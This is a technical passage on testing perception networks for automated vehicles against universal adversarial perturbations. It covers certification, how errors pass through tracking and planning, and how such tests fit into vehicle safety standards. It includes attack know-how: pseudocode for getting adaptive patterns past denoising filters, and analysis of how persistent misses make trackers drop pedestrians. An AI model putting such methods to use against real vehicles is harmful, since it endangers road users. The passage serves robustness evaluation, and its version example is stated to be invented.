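The experiment shows that the filters remove one adversarial pattern, but another might pass through them, so the results are not yet evidence of robustness. Bär and colleagues computed the pattern for ICNet alone and added the filters afterwards, so they did not optimize it to get past the filters. They also used a version of Fast Feature Fool, one of the weaker attacks on deep classifiers.

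An adaptive attack treats the filter and the network as one system. With *f* as the filter, it looks for the pattern that solves

$$\max_{\|r\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f(x_i+r)\big)$$

For non-local means, the tester can compute gradients through the filter. Quilting selects patches from a library, and that choice has no useful gradient. A common way round this is to run the real filter forwards but ignore it when computing the update:

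```
for each batch B of training images:
    z = f(x + r) for each image x in B     # the real filter
    g = average gradient of the loss with respect to z
    r = r + step · sign(g)                 # as if the filter had changed nothing
    cut every value of r back to the range from -ε to ε
```

The approximation is reasonable because a good denoising filter leaves most of the picture nearly unchanged. Bär and colleagues themselves note that other researchers have bypassed such defences by approximating the gradient. Croce and colleagues make a similar objection to two other denoising defences for segmentation, whose inventors tested them only with limited attacks.

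Random noise would look like a much better defence than it is if it were tested only with standard universal patterns. Xu and Singh added a small amount of noise to universal patterns on CIFAR-10 and counted how often a pattern still reached a 90% success rate. Patterns optimised to survive such changes reached that rate in more than 97% of trials, compared with at most 30% for patterns from the other methods.

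Some recent patterns also withstand simple countermeasures. Shen and colleagues report that their pattern against video networks stayed effective when they blurred the images slightly, dropped frames, removed small weights from the network or regularly gave the network the correct object mask again. *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (2026) finds that combining several prompts, fine-tuning the network's head and filtering over time do not restore SAM3's performance without drawbacks.

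### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proven limit on the damage that any perturbation within the budget can do. The program that computes it, called a verifier, often starts with the interval of values the budget allows for each pixel and calculates the possible range of every unit, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no perturbation within the budget can change the label.

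The ranges a verifier computes for a network's units are usually too wide because the calculation ignores dependencies between units. A verifier may therefore fail to certify an image that no perturbation can break. Sidibomma and Samavi (2026) write in *Cascading Robustness Verification* that exact verification is generally NP-hard, which makes it impractical for large networks, and that faster methods typically accept looser bounds. They add that a network trained for one verification method may do badly under another, so a low certified score isn't proof of a weakness.

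Certifying each image separately gives an especially weak guarantee against universal perturbations. In the example with patterns A and B, both frames are breakable, so separate certificates guarantee nothing, even though no single pattern can break both. *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) presents the first certification method that accounts for all images sharing the same pattern. It also shows how to extend the result from a random sample of images to the whole population, with a stated error bound.

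In *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, Xu and Singh (2024) trained classifiers specifically for such certificates. Their method, CITRUS, computes an adversarial perturbation for each image in a batch and adds it to the other images. It then trains the network to assign the correct label throughout the intervals around these perturbed images.

The verifier certifies test images in groups of five. For each group, it allows for the worst pattern against those five images. A single pattern for the whole test set can't do more damage to any group than that, so the average certified accuracy across the groups is a valid lower bound on accuracy for the whole test set. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8.

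| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy under any universal pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial | 87.3% | 0.0% |
| Universal adversarial | 94.3% | 0.9% |
| Universal adversarial, separate pattern for each class | 94.9% | 1.5% |
| CITRUS | 63.1% | 39.9% |

No universal pattern of up to eight grey levels can reduce the CITRUS network's accuracy on these test images below 39.9%. A test that only searches for patterns cannot establish such a lower bound. But the network misclassifies more than a third of clean images, which would be a poor trade-off in a vehicle.

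The 0.9% certified accuracy for universal adversarial training means only that the verifier can't rule out a pattern that ruins the network. Such a pattern may not exist. The true worst-case accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under the best known attack, and here that gap may be very wide.

Image size is a severe obstacle to certification. A CIFAR-10 image measures 32 by 32 pixels and has 3,072 values. A Cityscapes frame at half resolution has 512 times as many, and the network has to label each of its 524,288 pixels instead of giving one label to the whole image. On TinyImageNet, where images are 64 by 64 pixels, the CITRUS network reached a clean accuracy of 35.6% and a certified accuracy of 26.3% against perturbations of at most one grey level.

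Training and verification also take a long time for such small images. On one graphics card, training took about 20 hours for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 and 60 hours for TinyImageNet. Verifying a network on the full test set took another 11 hours for CIFAR-10 and 18 hours for TinyImageNet.

Considering several images together makes verification harder. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024) presents the verifier behind these results. In the worst case, the exact formulation needs one integer variable per image for each ReLU unit (a unit that sets negative values to zero). The seven-layer CIFAR-10 network has about 230,000 ReLU units, so a group of five images could require more than a million integer variables. Bounds computed beforehand determine the values of many of these variables, but a street segmentation network has far more units.

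Xu and Singh warn that their certificate could create a false sense of security where image-specific attacks are feasible, because it doesn't cover them.

### Rain, fog and unfamiliar streets

Robustness to universal perturbations does imply robustness to one kind of natural disturbance, sensor noise that is independent of the scene. Such noise amounts to a random choice of pattern, and the average damage over many patterns can't exceed the damage of the worst one:

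$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[\mathbb{E}_x[\ell(x+r)]\big]\ \le\ \max_r\,\mathbb{E}_x[\ell(x+r)]$$

This holds even if the noise changes with every frame, as long as it stays within the budget. But real sensor noise depends partly on brightness, and in the dark it can exceed a small budget. The inequality also requires that no damaging pattern exists, which a passed test doesn't establish. Klingner and Fingscheidt's comparison showed that robustness to noise doesn't imply robustness to computed perturbations.

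Fog falls outside the test because it changes each image differently and by too much. In a simple model, 70% of the light from an object reaches the camera and the fog adds the rest at a grey value of 200. A pedestrian's dark coat with a value of 40 then appears at 88, a change of 48 grey levels, while the wall behind it goes from 160 to 172, so the contrast between them shrinks from 120 to 84. A perturbation limited to 10 grey levels can't produce these changes, and because it is the same for every image, it can't adjust to where the pedestrian is.

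Mummadi and colleagues' explanation of their Cityscapes results suggests that a network hardened with shared training might cope better with a dirty lens than with fog. Raindrops and dirt on the lens add structure to the image, as universal patterns do, while blur and fog weaken the structure already there. This hypothesis is plausible, but their main experiments don't include dirty lenses or fog.

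Robust training could also have the opposite effect, because it can damage ordinary performance. In tests by Halmosi and colleagues, training DeepLabv3 only on perturbed images raised its pooled mIoU under attack from zero to 20.7%, but lowered its mIoU on clean Cityscapes frames from 67.0% to 33.3%. A network that loses half its score in good conditions is unlikely to outperform the normally trained one in rain.

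Making a segmentation network robust to adversarial perturbations can reduce its accuracy on clean images only slightly. Croce and colleagues started from an image classifier that was already robust, and their segmentation network scored 75.9% on clean general photographs, compared with 77.2% after normal training. This removes one reason to expect robust networks to perform worse in bad weather, but it doesn't show that they perform better.

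A failure is better evidence about new locations than a pass is. Metzen and colleagues' pattern for hiding pedestrians kept most of its effect on the CamVid dataset, so the weakness it exposed wasn't limited to the original streets. A pass applies only to the kind of images used in the test. In a new city, the network may miss pedestrians because of unfamiliar clothing or street furniture, even without a perturbation.

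Neither Mummadi and colleagues nor Halmosi and colleagues compare their hardened networks in real rain, fog or darkness in their main experiments. Finding out whether networks that resist universal patterns also make fewer errors in real bad weather would require ranking many networks on both measures. The networks would need similar performance on clean images, because otherwise the generally better ones might do better on both.

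## From a wrong perception output to vehicle behaviour

A car might still brake in time for many of the pedestrians its perception network misses under a perturbation. After the network runs, other software tracks objects, combines sensor data, predicts how everything will move, plans a path and operates the brakes. Each of these steps can absorb an error, pass it on or amplify it.

### From the network to the brakes

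A tracker links detections of an object in successive frames into a track, which records the object's position and speed. To keep the vehicle from braking for a single false box, the tracker creates a track only after several detections. It also keeps the track for a while after the object disappears. Wang, Luo and colleagues list typical settings in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023). Apollo, Baidu's driving software, needs four detections in a row to create a track and six misses in a row to delete it. Autoware.AI, another driving package, needs three and five.

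Trackers also smooth positions, often with a Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with a prediction from the earlier ones. If the position errors are independent from frame to frame and typically one metre, averaging ten frames reduces the error to about 0.3 metres. But if the network places a pedestrian one metre too far left in all ten frames, the average is still one metre off.

A fusion system that accepts any object reported by either camera or lidar will detect a pedestrian whom only the camera network has missed, but it will also brake for objects that the camera network falsely reports. Networks that learn how to fuse the sensors have no such explicit rule. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the driving simulator CARLA. The attacks blurred the camera images, added coloured strips or inserted ghost objects, and left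 all other sensors intact. In the worst case the driving score fell by 99%, so a working lidar doesn't guarantee that fusion will correct a camera error.

At the prediction step, a small position error can affect whether the software expects a conflict. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes an attack on vehicles that share lidar data, again in CARLA. A stopped car slightly blocked the lane, and the attacker shifted its reported position until it appeared to be outside the lane. In 4 of 10 runs the approaching vehicle braked late, and the time to collision fell from 2.6 seconds to below 1.5. In the worst run the vehicle was still moving at 22 km/h with 0.1 seconds left before collision. The attack falsified positions rather than images, but a perception network that misplaced the car by the same amount would cause the same prediction error.

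Planning can turn a small change into a different manoeuvre. Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, attacked four planners that score each path in a fixed set and drive the highest-scoring one. If a safe path scores 0.51 and an unsafe one 0.49, a shift of just over 0.02 between them makes the planner choose the unsafe one. With image-specific perturbations of 8 grey levels on the front camera, the planners chose paths that led to collisions in 26% to 51% of scenarios. Some of the planners also estimate each path's collision risk, but from the same corrupted image features. None of the four checks the chosen path against the scene geometry afterwards.

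A separate check can still stop an error after the network has planned a wrong path. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested adversarial patches on three publicly available driving systems in the CARLA simulator. Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three. Patches designed to steer it out of its lane misled the networks of two systems, TCP and NEAT, but both cars stayed on course. TCP has a rule that follows the GPS route when the network's path deviates too far from it, and the car left its lane only after the researchers disabled this rule. NEAT stayed on course even with its own rule disabled, probably because of the controller that converts the planned path into steering commands.

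These systems could check steering against the route, but they couldn't use the route to tell that a stop was unnecessary. A route check also wouldn't detect that perception had missed a pedestrian, since the route prescribes driving straight on.

### When every frame contains the same error

Suppose a tracker confirms a pedestrian once the network has detected them in at least three of five consecutive frames, and the network misses pedestrians in 40% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of confirmation within the first five frames is

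$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{5-k}\approx 68\%$$

At 20 frames per second, two seconds contain eight separate groups of five frames. The chance that the tracker fails in all eight is 0.317<sup>8</sup>, or about 0.01%, and counting overlapping groups reduces it further. Independent misses therefore delay confirmation but almost never prevent it.

Now suppose that the pattern hides the same 40% of pedestrians in every frame and has no effect on the others. The average miss rate is still 40%, but the tracker never confirms those pedestrians.

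| Misses per frame | Independent misses: unconfirmed after 5 frames | Independent misses: unconfirmed after 40 frames | Persistent misses: unconfirmed after 5 or 40 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | almost 0% | 10% |
| 40% | 32% | at most 0.01% | 40% |
| 70% | 84% | at most 24% | 70% |

In the last row, independent misses are worse than persistent ones over the first five frames, because three detections rarely fall close together. Over two seconds, persistent misses are much worse. Real errors will often lie between these extremes. If half of the pedestrians are each either detected in every frame or missed in every frame, and the other half have independent outcomes, the correlation between frames is 0.5. At a 40% miss rate, about 20% of pedestrians then remain unconfirmed after two seconds.

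Persistent misses also matter for a pedestrian whom the tracker has already confirmed. If the detector misses the pedestrian in 40% of frames, independently from frame to frame, the chance that any given six frames all lack a detection is 0.4%. If it misses the pedestrian in every frame, Apollo's six-frame rule deletes the track after 0.3 seconds.

A universal perturbation tends to produce persistent errors. It adds the same values to every frame, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a pedestrian the detector misses in one frame will probably be missed in the next. Random sensor noise, by contrast, changes with each frame, and a raindrop usually covers only part of the view. The miss may still end as the car approaches, because the pedestrian grows and moves across the image and so falls under a different part of the pattern. A miss rate computed on unconnected photographs doesn't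 measure how long a miss lasts, so the tester needs video and should report the length of each gap in detection.

### Stop signs that the car still obeyed

Wang and colleagues asked whether successful attacks on stop-sign detection make a car run the sign. They printed altered signs based on three earlier attacks, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often four detectors found them at each distance. In a driving simulator, they randomly deleted stop-sign detections to match the measured rates. The simulated car had a Kalman-filter tracker, a planner from Apollo and a widely used type of speed controller. It made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour (40 to 56 km/h).

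None of the attacks made the car cross the stop line in any setting in which it obeyed the normal sign. The most effective attack had a 71% success rate against the YOLOv2 detector, but this figure exaggerates the difference between the attack's effect on the network and its effect on the car. It is an average over nine distance ranges, and in five of them YOLOv2 didn't detect the unaltered sign either. Averaged in the same way, the miss rate for the unaltered sign is 66%, so the attack added only about five percentage points.

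The distance at which misses occur matters more than the average miss rate. At 35 miles per hour, a car needs about 20 metres to stop with hard braking (6 m/s²) and 36 metres with gentle braking (3.4 m/s²). An attack that works only beyond 36 metres is harmless with either kind of braking, because the car can still detect the sign in time. One older attack on YOLOv5 was effective at distances beyond 30 metres. With gentle braking, it caused violations in 20% of runs under Apollo's tracker settings and 50% under Autoware.AI's. With hard braking, it caused none.

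Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to weight sign sizes by how often they appear as a car approaches, leaving out distances at which the car could no longer stop. A sign's size in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so at constant speed the sign appears small in many frames and large in only a few. On YOLOv5, the redesign raised the average success rate from 41% to 62%, but violations at 35 miles per hour rose from 0% to 100%, a much larger change than the averages would suggest.

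The older attacks also led to collisions with pedestrians wearing an adversarial T-shirt, in 47% of runs on average and in 82% after the same redesign. These figures have no baseline with an ordinary T-shirt, which matters especially for YOLOv2 because it detected distant stop signs poorly.

For universal perturbations, the study's main weakness is that the simulator deleted each detection independently. At a miss rate of 60%, the probability that six given frames all lack a detection is 4.7%. If a printed sign causes misses that persist from one frame to the next, this probability is higher, up to 60% if they persist across all six frames. The zero violations may therefore result partly from the simulation method.

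### Traffic signs in commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) drove four 2023 and 2024 car models past stop signs and speed limit signs carrying adversarial stickers. They computed the stickers on publicly available detectors and tested 30 combinations of sticker, sign and car, three times each. The car recognised the sign every time in 28 combinations and failed every time in the other two. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transferred attacks in the original papers.

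Both successful stickers hid the stop sign from the same car model. Two of the six attacks on that model's stop-sign recognition worked, and both worked every time, so it was more vulnerable than the average success rate of 6.7% suggests.

One reason for the many failures is memory. Three of the four models remembered a sign that they had seen for only one second, even after it had been out of sight for a minute, and forgot it only on driving past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed during the whole approach. If the approach consists of *m* segments, each long enough for the car to memorise the sign, and the attack succeeds in segment *j* with probability *f<sub>j</sub>*, then the chances of hiding a real sign and of making a false one appear are

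$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{j=1}^{m}f_j \qquad P_{\text{appear}}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j)$$

If an attack has a 50% success rate in each of five segments, it hides a real sign in all five 3% of the time and makes a false sign appear in at least one 97% of the time. A success rate averaged over frames can therefore overstate a hiding attack and understate one that creates a false sign. Wang and colleagues applied the hiding formula to an older sticker attack and found that its average success rate of 57% fell to 6.6%.

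These formulas also assume independence between segments. If a pattern hides a sign throughout half of all approaches and never in the others, the chance of hiding it is 50% instead of the 3% the formulas give.

The researchers drove at only 5 miles per hour for safety, which gave the cars more chances to memorise the sign. If the sign is visible for 30 metres, the car needs one second to memorise it, and the attack succeeds in 80% of segments, the approach at 5 miles per hour has about 13 segments and the formula gives a 5% chance of hiding the sign. At 35 miles per hour, the approach has about two segments and the chance is 65%. The 28 failed combinations are therefore good evidence that memory helps, but weaker evidence that the attacks would fail at normal road speeds.

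### Letting the network drive

A closed-loop test shows effects that recorded frames can't, because the vehicle's reactions change the next image. If a car drifts to the left, its camera captures the lane from a new angle. The car may then steer back, or it may reach a position that wasn't in the network's training data. Zhang and colleagues measured large steering errors, but only on recorded frames, so their results don't show which of the two would happen.

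Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, used online testing to compare 32 types of non-adversarial image perturbation, such as noise, blur, fog and colour changes. They tested DAVE-2, a network that keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed, with each perturbation on ten roads at five intensities, which gave 50 runs per perturbation in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. Without perturbations, the car completed every road in both simulators.

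Each simulator had 1,650 perturbed runs, counting increased and decreased saturation separately. In Udacity, the car left the road in 315 runs and ran out of time in 111. In Donkey Car, the totals were 177 and 67. Lambertenghi and colleagues also measured how most of the perturbations affected SegFormer's segmentation of recorded frames. The table gives a selection of the results.

| Perturbation | SegFormer, average IoU | Udacity: off the road / out of time | Donkey Car: off the road / out of time |
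|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 |
| False colour | 0.50 | 38 / 0 | 5 / 4 |
| Snow | 0.64 | 35 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Sharpening | 0.66 | 20 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 4 / 1 | 17 / 7 |
| Increased saturation | 0.65 | 11 / 5 | 0 / 27 |

Impulse noise was among the most damaging perturbations for segmentation but caused only two failures in 100 drives. Sharpening left segmentation intact but forced the car off the road 20 times in the Udacity simulator. The segmentation results come from SegFormer and the driving results from DAVE-2, so the table shows that one network's result can't substitute for another's. It doesn't show whether a network's own errors predict its driving. Results also varied greatly between simulators, which Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute to differences in how the simulators model the car's movement.

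*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares recorded and reactive (closed-loop) tests more directly. It uses the same planners in both, though it studies dangerous traffic situations rather than pixel perturbations. Training the planner DiffusionDrive on one set of adversarial scenes gave it the best collision rate on recorded scenes, but its closed-loop collision rate was 38.8%, compared with 37.5% without that training. Another training set produced a worse result on recorded scenes but cut the closed-loop collision rate to 19.2%.

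The same kind of test can be used for universal perturbations. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes computing one noise pattern from CARLA images and adding it to the input of two driving networks, UniAD and VAD, as they drove in the simulator. This reproduces the pattern's persistence without assuming anything about tracking.

The driving score can be similar for very different failures. Sahu and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. A car that freezes after 1% of the route scores 1, while one that completes the route but hits seven pedestrians scores 0.8. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore reports blocked, off-road and collision rates separately, which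 distinguishes a frozen car from one that the attack has driven off the road.

### Whether network tests exaggerate

There is good evidence that a network-level result can overstate the danger. Cars obeyed stop signs that a detector often missed, most commercial cars recognised the altered signs, and a GPS rule cancelled wrong steering commands. A 50% miss rate is therefore far from a 50% chance of an accident.

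Trackers and sign memories absorb errors because the network is right some of the time. A universal pattern that hides the same pedestrian in every frame removes the correct detections they need. Only a source of information that the pattern doesn't affect, such as radar or lidar, can then help, and the Transfuser and Interfuser results show that a system may fail to use it.

System tests can also miss such failures because they usually have few runs. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be up to 26% after ten runs with no violation, and up to 63% after three runs with no failure. If a pattern hides a pedestrian for the whole approach in 1% of cases, ten runs have less than a 10% chance of including such a case, and the tester would need 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. Averaging then almost hides the failure, since a car that hits one pedestrian in 100 otherwise perfect routes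 still has an average driving score of 99.5 instead of 100.

### Carrying measured errors into simulation

Simulating hundreds of vehicle approaches with realistic camera images and the real network takes a lot of computing time. A perception error model avoids this by replacing the sensor and the network with a statistical description of their mistakes. The simulator supplies the true list of objects, the model deletes or moves some of them and adds false ones, and the planner reacts to the altered list. Wang and colleagues used a simple model of this kind when they deleted stop signs at random, with a miss rate that depended only on distance.

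For a universal perturbation, the model also needs a memory. The simplest version gives each object two states, detected and missed. In every frame a detected object becomes missed with probability *a*, and a missed one becomes detected again with probability *b*. In the long run, the miss rate and the average length of a gap in frames are

$$\text{miss rate}=\frac{a}{a+b} \qquad \text{average gap}=\frac{1}{b}$$

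With *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.6, misses are independent, 40% of frames lack a detection, and the average gap is 1.7 frames. With *a* = 0.033 and *b* = 0.05, the miss rate is still 40%, but the average gap is 20 frames, or one second. The share of gaps that last at least six frames, long enough for Apollo to delete the track, is (1 − *b*)<sup>5</sup>, which is 1% in the first case and 77% in the second.

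A tester would estimate *a* and *b* from videos with and without the pattern, separately for each class, distance range and degree of occlusion. The tester would then run both models in the same simulated traffic and compare the number of collisions to measure the pattern's effect. Thousands of runs are practical because the simulation does not render images.

The model doesn't represent how errors depend on the image. If a pattern hides pedestrians only in front of brick walls, the model spreads these missed detections over all backgrounds, so it predicts occasional failures on many streets instead of consistent failure on one. If each object has its own random state, the model also can't reproduce the case in which the pattern hides a whole group at once. When the car brakes or swerves, the model can only reuse the error rates from the recorded drives, because it can't compute what the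 network would output for the new view.

A two-state model also assumes that the longer a gap is, the rarer it is. With *b* = 0.05, fewer than 1% of gaps last longer than 100 frames, or five seconds. This assumption fails when a pedestrian stays hidden until the collision, so the tester should replay the longest gaps from the videos unchanged as well as simulate random ones.

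## Placing the test in a validation procedure

Road-vehicle standards treat inadequate performance and deliberate attacks separately. A universal perturbation doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it can expose a weakness in the network, but in practice only an attacker would put such a pattern into the image.

### The safety route

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, covers hazards from malfunctions such as a broken circuit or a software fault. A perception network that misses a pedestrian is usually running as its developers built it, so the error isn't a malfunction. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such errors. It defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which include gaps in the specification and inadequate performance.

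ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse, and the July 2026 working draft of its revision keeps both exclusions. A manufacturer therefore can't use the standard to argue that a car withstands attackers, but can use a universal perturbation to look for an insufficiency.

The analysis in ISO's standard pairs insufficiencies with triggering conditions, the circumstances in traffic that turn an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. Low sun on a wet road could be such a condition. Engineers then judge whether the system's response is acceptable and modify the function if it isn't.

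A computed pattern is a poor triggering condition because it practically never arises by chance. If engineers multiplied the harm by the probability of encountering the pattern in ordinary traffic, the risk from even a total failure would look acceptable. The failure matters for SOTIF only if something that occurs on the road exposes the same weakness, so the tester has to look for ordinary images with a similar effect.

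Yan and Yin are more optimistic. They note that adversarial examples are usually treated as a cybersecurity topic, but suggest that universal ones could simulate bad weather and sensor failures and so serve as SOTIF test cases. To support this, they cite a benchmark of common image corruptions and a study of procedural noise, which is generated by a formula. Neither work relies on gradients from the network under test, so they only weakly support using optimised patterns to simulate weather.

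ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both safety standards to AI. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which is less formal than an international standard. ISO considers it impossible to give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes quickly. Each project instead has to build its own assurance argument, a safety case for the AI parts of the vehicle.

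The scope of ISO/PAS 8800 also excludes the details of particular methods, and ISO gives deep neural networks as an example. The document does cover test methods for AI components, the design of metrics and thresholds, and revalidation after retraining. A universal perturbation test would fit among those test methods, but the manufacturer has to justify including it. A proposed second part would have contained general requirements, but ISO abandoned it in March 2026.

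For more on robustness, ISO/PAS 8800 refers to ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, an overview of ways to assess neural networks. The second part, ISO/IEC 24029-2, covers formal methods, which prove properties of a network mathematically.

### The security route

Under ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, engineers list possible attacks, then rate the harm each could do and how feasible it is. Feasibility depends on factors such as the time, expertise, access and equipment an attacker needs. A high miss rate under a universal pattern can raise the harm rating, but it hardly affects feasibility. An attack that requires opening the car and tampering with the camera's data link stays difficult however well the pattern works.

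UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) sets the conditions for approving a vehicle type's cybersecurity. The manufacturer must carry out an exhaustive risk assessment, put proportionate mitigations in place and test their effectiveness before approval. The approval authority, or a technical service working for it, then runs a sample of tests on a vehicle, focusing on the risks the assessment rated as high.

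The regulation's annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider. Several of them resemble the routes by which a universal pattern or a related attack could reach the network. The regulation never mentions adversarial perturbations, and the matching in this table is an interpretation.

| Route into the image | Closest threat in the annex | Listed mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Added hardware on the camera's data link | Unauthorised hardware for a "man-in-the-middle" attack | Prevent and detect unauthorised access |
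| Malware on the chip that runs the network | Malicious software | Access control for data and code |
| Hardware trojan in that chip | Hardware engineered to enable an attack | Good cybersecurity practice in development |
| Images shared between vehicles | Malicious vehicle-to-vehicle messages | Verify authenticity and integrity |
| Electromagnetic injection | Interference with sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access |
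| Sticker on the lens | Manipulation of the information a sensor collects | Prevent and detect unauthorised access |
| Patch beside the road | No clear match | None listed |

Some of these mitigations would do little. A transmitter beside the car needs no remote access to its computers, so controls on remote access won't stop it. An attacker who controls another vehicle can send an authentic message that contains a perturbed image. In such cases the manufacturer has to find another appropriate mitigation. It must also assess relevant risks that the annex doesn't list, which could include roadside patches.

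The listed mitigations don't include making the network more robust, so a manufacturer could meet the regulation by protecting the data link and never run a universal perturbation test. If it claims robust training as a mitigation, it has to test whether that training works, and a universal perturbation would be one reasonable test. Suppliers can't simply refuse to cooperate on grounds of secrecy, because UNECE requires them or the manufacturer to give the authority, in confidence, enough information for its checks. However, network weights do not appear in the text.

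Gao's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, also finds the regulation's coverage of attacks on sensors limited. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, supported the thesis. This support is some of the little evidence of interest from an approval body, but it does not show that RDW requires such tests.

Gao attacked a traffic sign detector on 200 images, using only its labels and confidence scores to estimate gradients. The share of failed detections rose from 27% after the first round of changes to 61% after the tenth. Each perturbation was made for a single image, so the experiment did not test robustness to universal perturbations.

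### Rules on automated driving and AI

Automated vehicles also have their own approval rules. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, and Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles. According to Gao, the UN regulation doesn't explicitly address sensor robustness against adversarial attacks, and the EU regulation doesn't address the problem thoroughly. These rules may change. The UN forum that writes vehicle regulations has an informal working group on AI, and GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, listed the group's third session for November 2025.

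Article 15 of the EU AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and mentions adversarial examples, though not universal perturbations. The article doesn't apply directly to cars, because the act exempts products under EU vehicle approval law from most of its provisions. Instead, the European Commission has to take the act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under that law.

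The clearest call for universal perturbation tests still comes from the volume that grew out of the KI Absicherung project. Its editors recommend including them in every test suite, but this is a research recommendation with no legal force.

### From the hazard to a repaired network

A manufacturer that wants to run the test has to design its own procedure. The example below continues with version 4.2 of the segmentation network, whose worst universal pattern hid 104 of 120 relevant pedestrians at ε = 5. The network, results and limits are all invented.

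The engineers first define the operating conditions (city streets by day, at up to 50 km/h) and the hazard (the car fails to brake for a pedestrian in its path). With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a car at 50 km/h has to brake at more than 2 m/s² to stop for a pedestrian closer than about 52 metres, and at more than 6 m/s² for one closer than about 20 metres. It covers the distance between these points in 2.3 seconds, or 46 frames. The hazard therefore arises if the car fails to detect the pedestrian in all 46 frames, but not if it misses only one.

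The plan then states the purpose of the test, which here is to find a shared fault. The perturbation is limited to five grey levels, which is small enough that people shown the perturbed frames still see every pedestrian. A security team that wants to imitate an attacker writes a separate plan with different limits.

The engineers then set the acceptance limits in writing before anyone computes a pattern. The worst pattern may hide at most 5% of relevant pedestrians, and a repaired version must not miss more pedestrians in clean frames than version 4.2 does. The second limit rules out a repair that protects against a rare pattern but worsens detection in everyday driving.

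The plan must also state whether the 5% limit applies to the measured share or to the highest share compatible with the data. If a pattern hides 4 of 120 pedestrians, the measured share is 3.3%, but the true share could be up to 7.5% at 95% confidence. To keep this upper bound below 5%, the tester needs at least 59 independent pedestrians if the pattern hides none, 181 if it hides four and 260 if it hides seven.

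When the patterns cause a clear failure, the engineers first rule out mistakes in the test itself. For instance, they check that a pattern of zeros reproduces the clean results exactly and that the colour channels are in the right order. Then they sort the pedestrians the system no longer recognises by size, position and background, and check which labels replaced them. They also apply only the left or right half of the pattern to see whether a pedestrian disappears because of changes nearby or elsewhere in the frame.

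In the example, 80 of the 104 lost pedestrians stood in front of buildings, and the network labelled most of their pixels as building. The pattern contains many fine vertical lines, so the engineers look for ordinary scenes with such lines behind pedestrians. In clean frames, version 4.2 misses 48 of 240 pedestrians in front of scaffolding or railings, but 24 of 240 in front of plain walls. Scaffolding is a triggering condition that occurs on real streets, so this finding is relevant to SOTIF even if nobody attacks the car.

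The repair takes three attempts. The engineers compare them on the frames reserved for choosing patterns.

| Invented version | Training | Missed in clean frames | Lost under version 4.2's worst pattern | Lost under the worst fresh pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | Normal | 10% | 89% | 89% |
| 4.3 | Adds the 12 stored patterns | 10% | 3% | 64% |
| 4.4 | Shared adversarial training | 15% | 2% | 2% |
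| 4.5 | As 4.4, with more clean images and more pedestrians in front of scaffolding | 10% | 3% | 3% |

Version 4.3 resists the stored patterns but not new ones, so a retest with only the stored patterns would have passed a vulnerable network. Version 4.4 resists both but misses more pedestrians in ordinary traffic, which breaks the second limit. Only version 4.5 is worth a final test.

The final test needs fresh frames as well as fresh patterns. The engineers used the failures in the original reporting frames to repair the network, so those frames are now development data. For the final test, the engineers record 334 relevant pedestrians in new cities, each in a separate sequence. In clean frames, version 4.5 misses 34 of them and version 4.2 misses 35. The worst fresh pattern hides seven (2.3%) of the 300 pedestrians that version 4.5 finds, with an upper bound of 4.3%. The engineers chose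 that pattern using other frames, so the bound needs no correction for the 11 patterns they didn't use.

### The safety-case fragment

This result supports only a narrow claim. In the safety case, the entry might look like this:

| Part | Invented content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On daytime city streets, none of the 12 patterns of up to five grey levels makes version 4.5 lose more than 5% of the pedestrians for whom the car has to brake |
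| Higher claim it supports | The network has no widespread weakness in recognising pedestrians in these conditions |
| Evidence from the patterns | The worst of 12 fresh patterns, chosen on separate frames, hid 7 of 300 pedestrians; random noise of the same size hid 3 |
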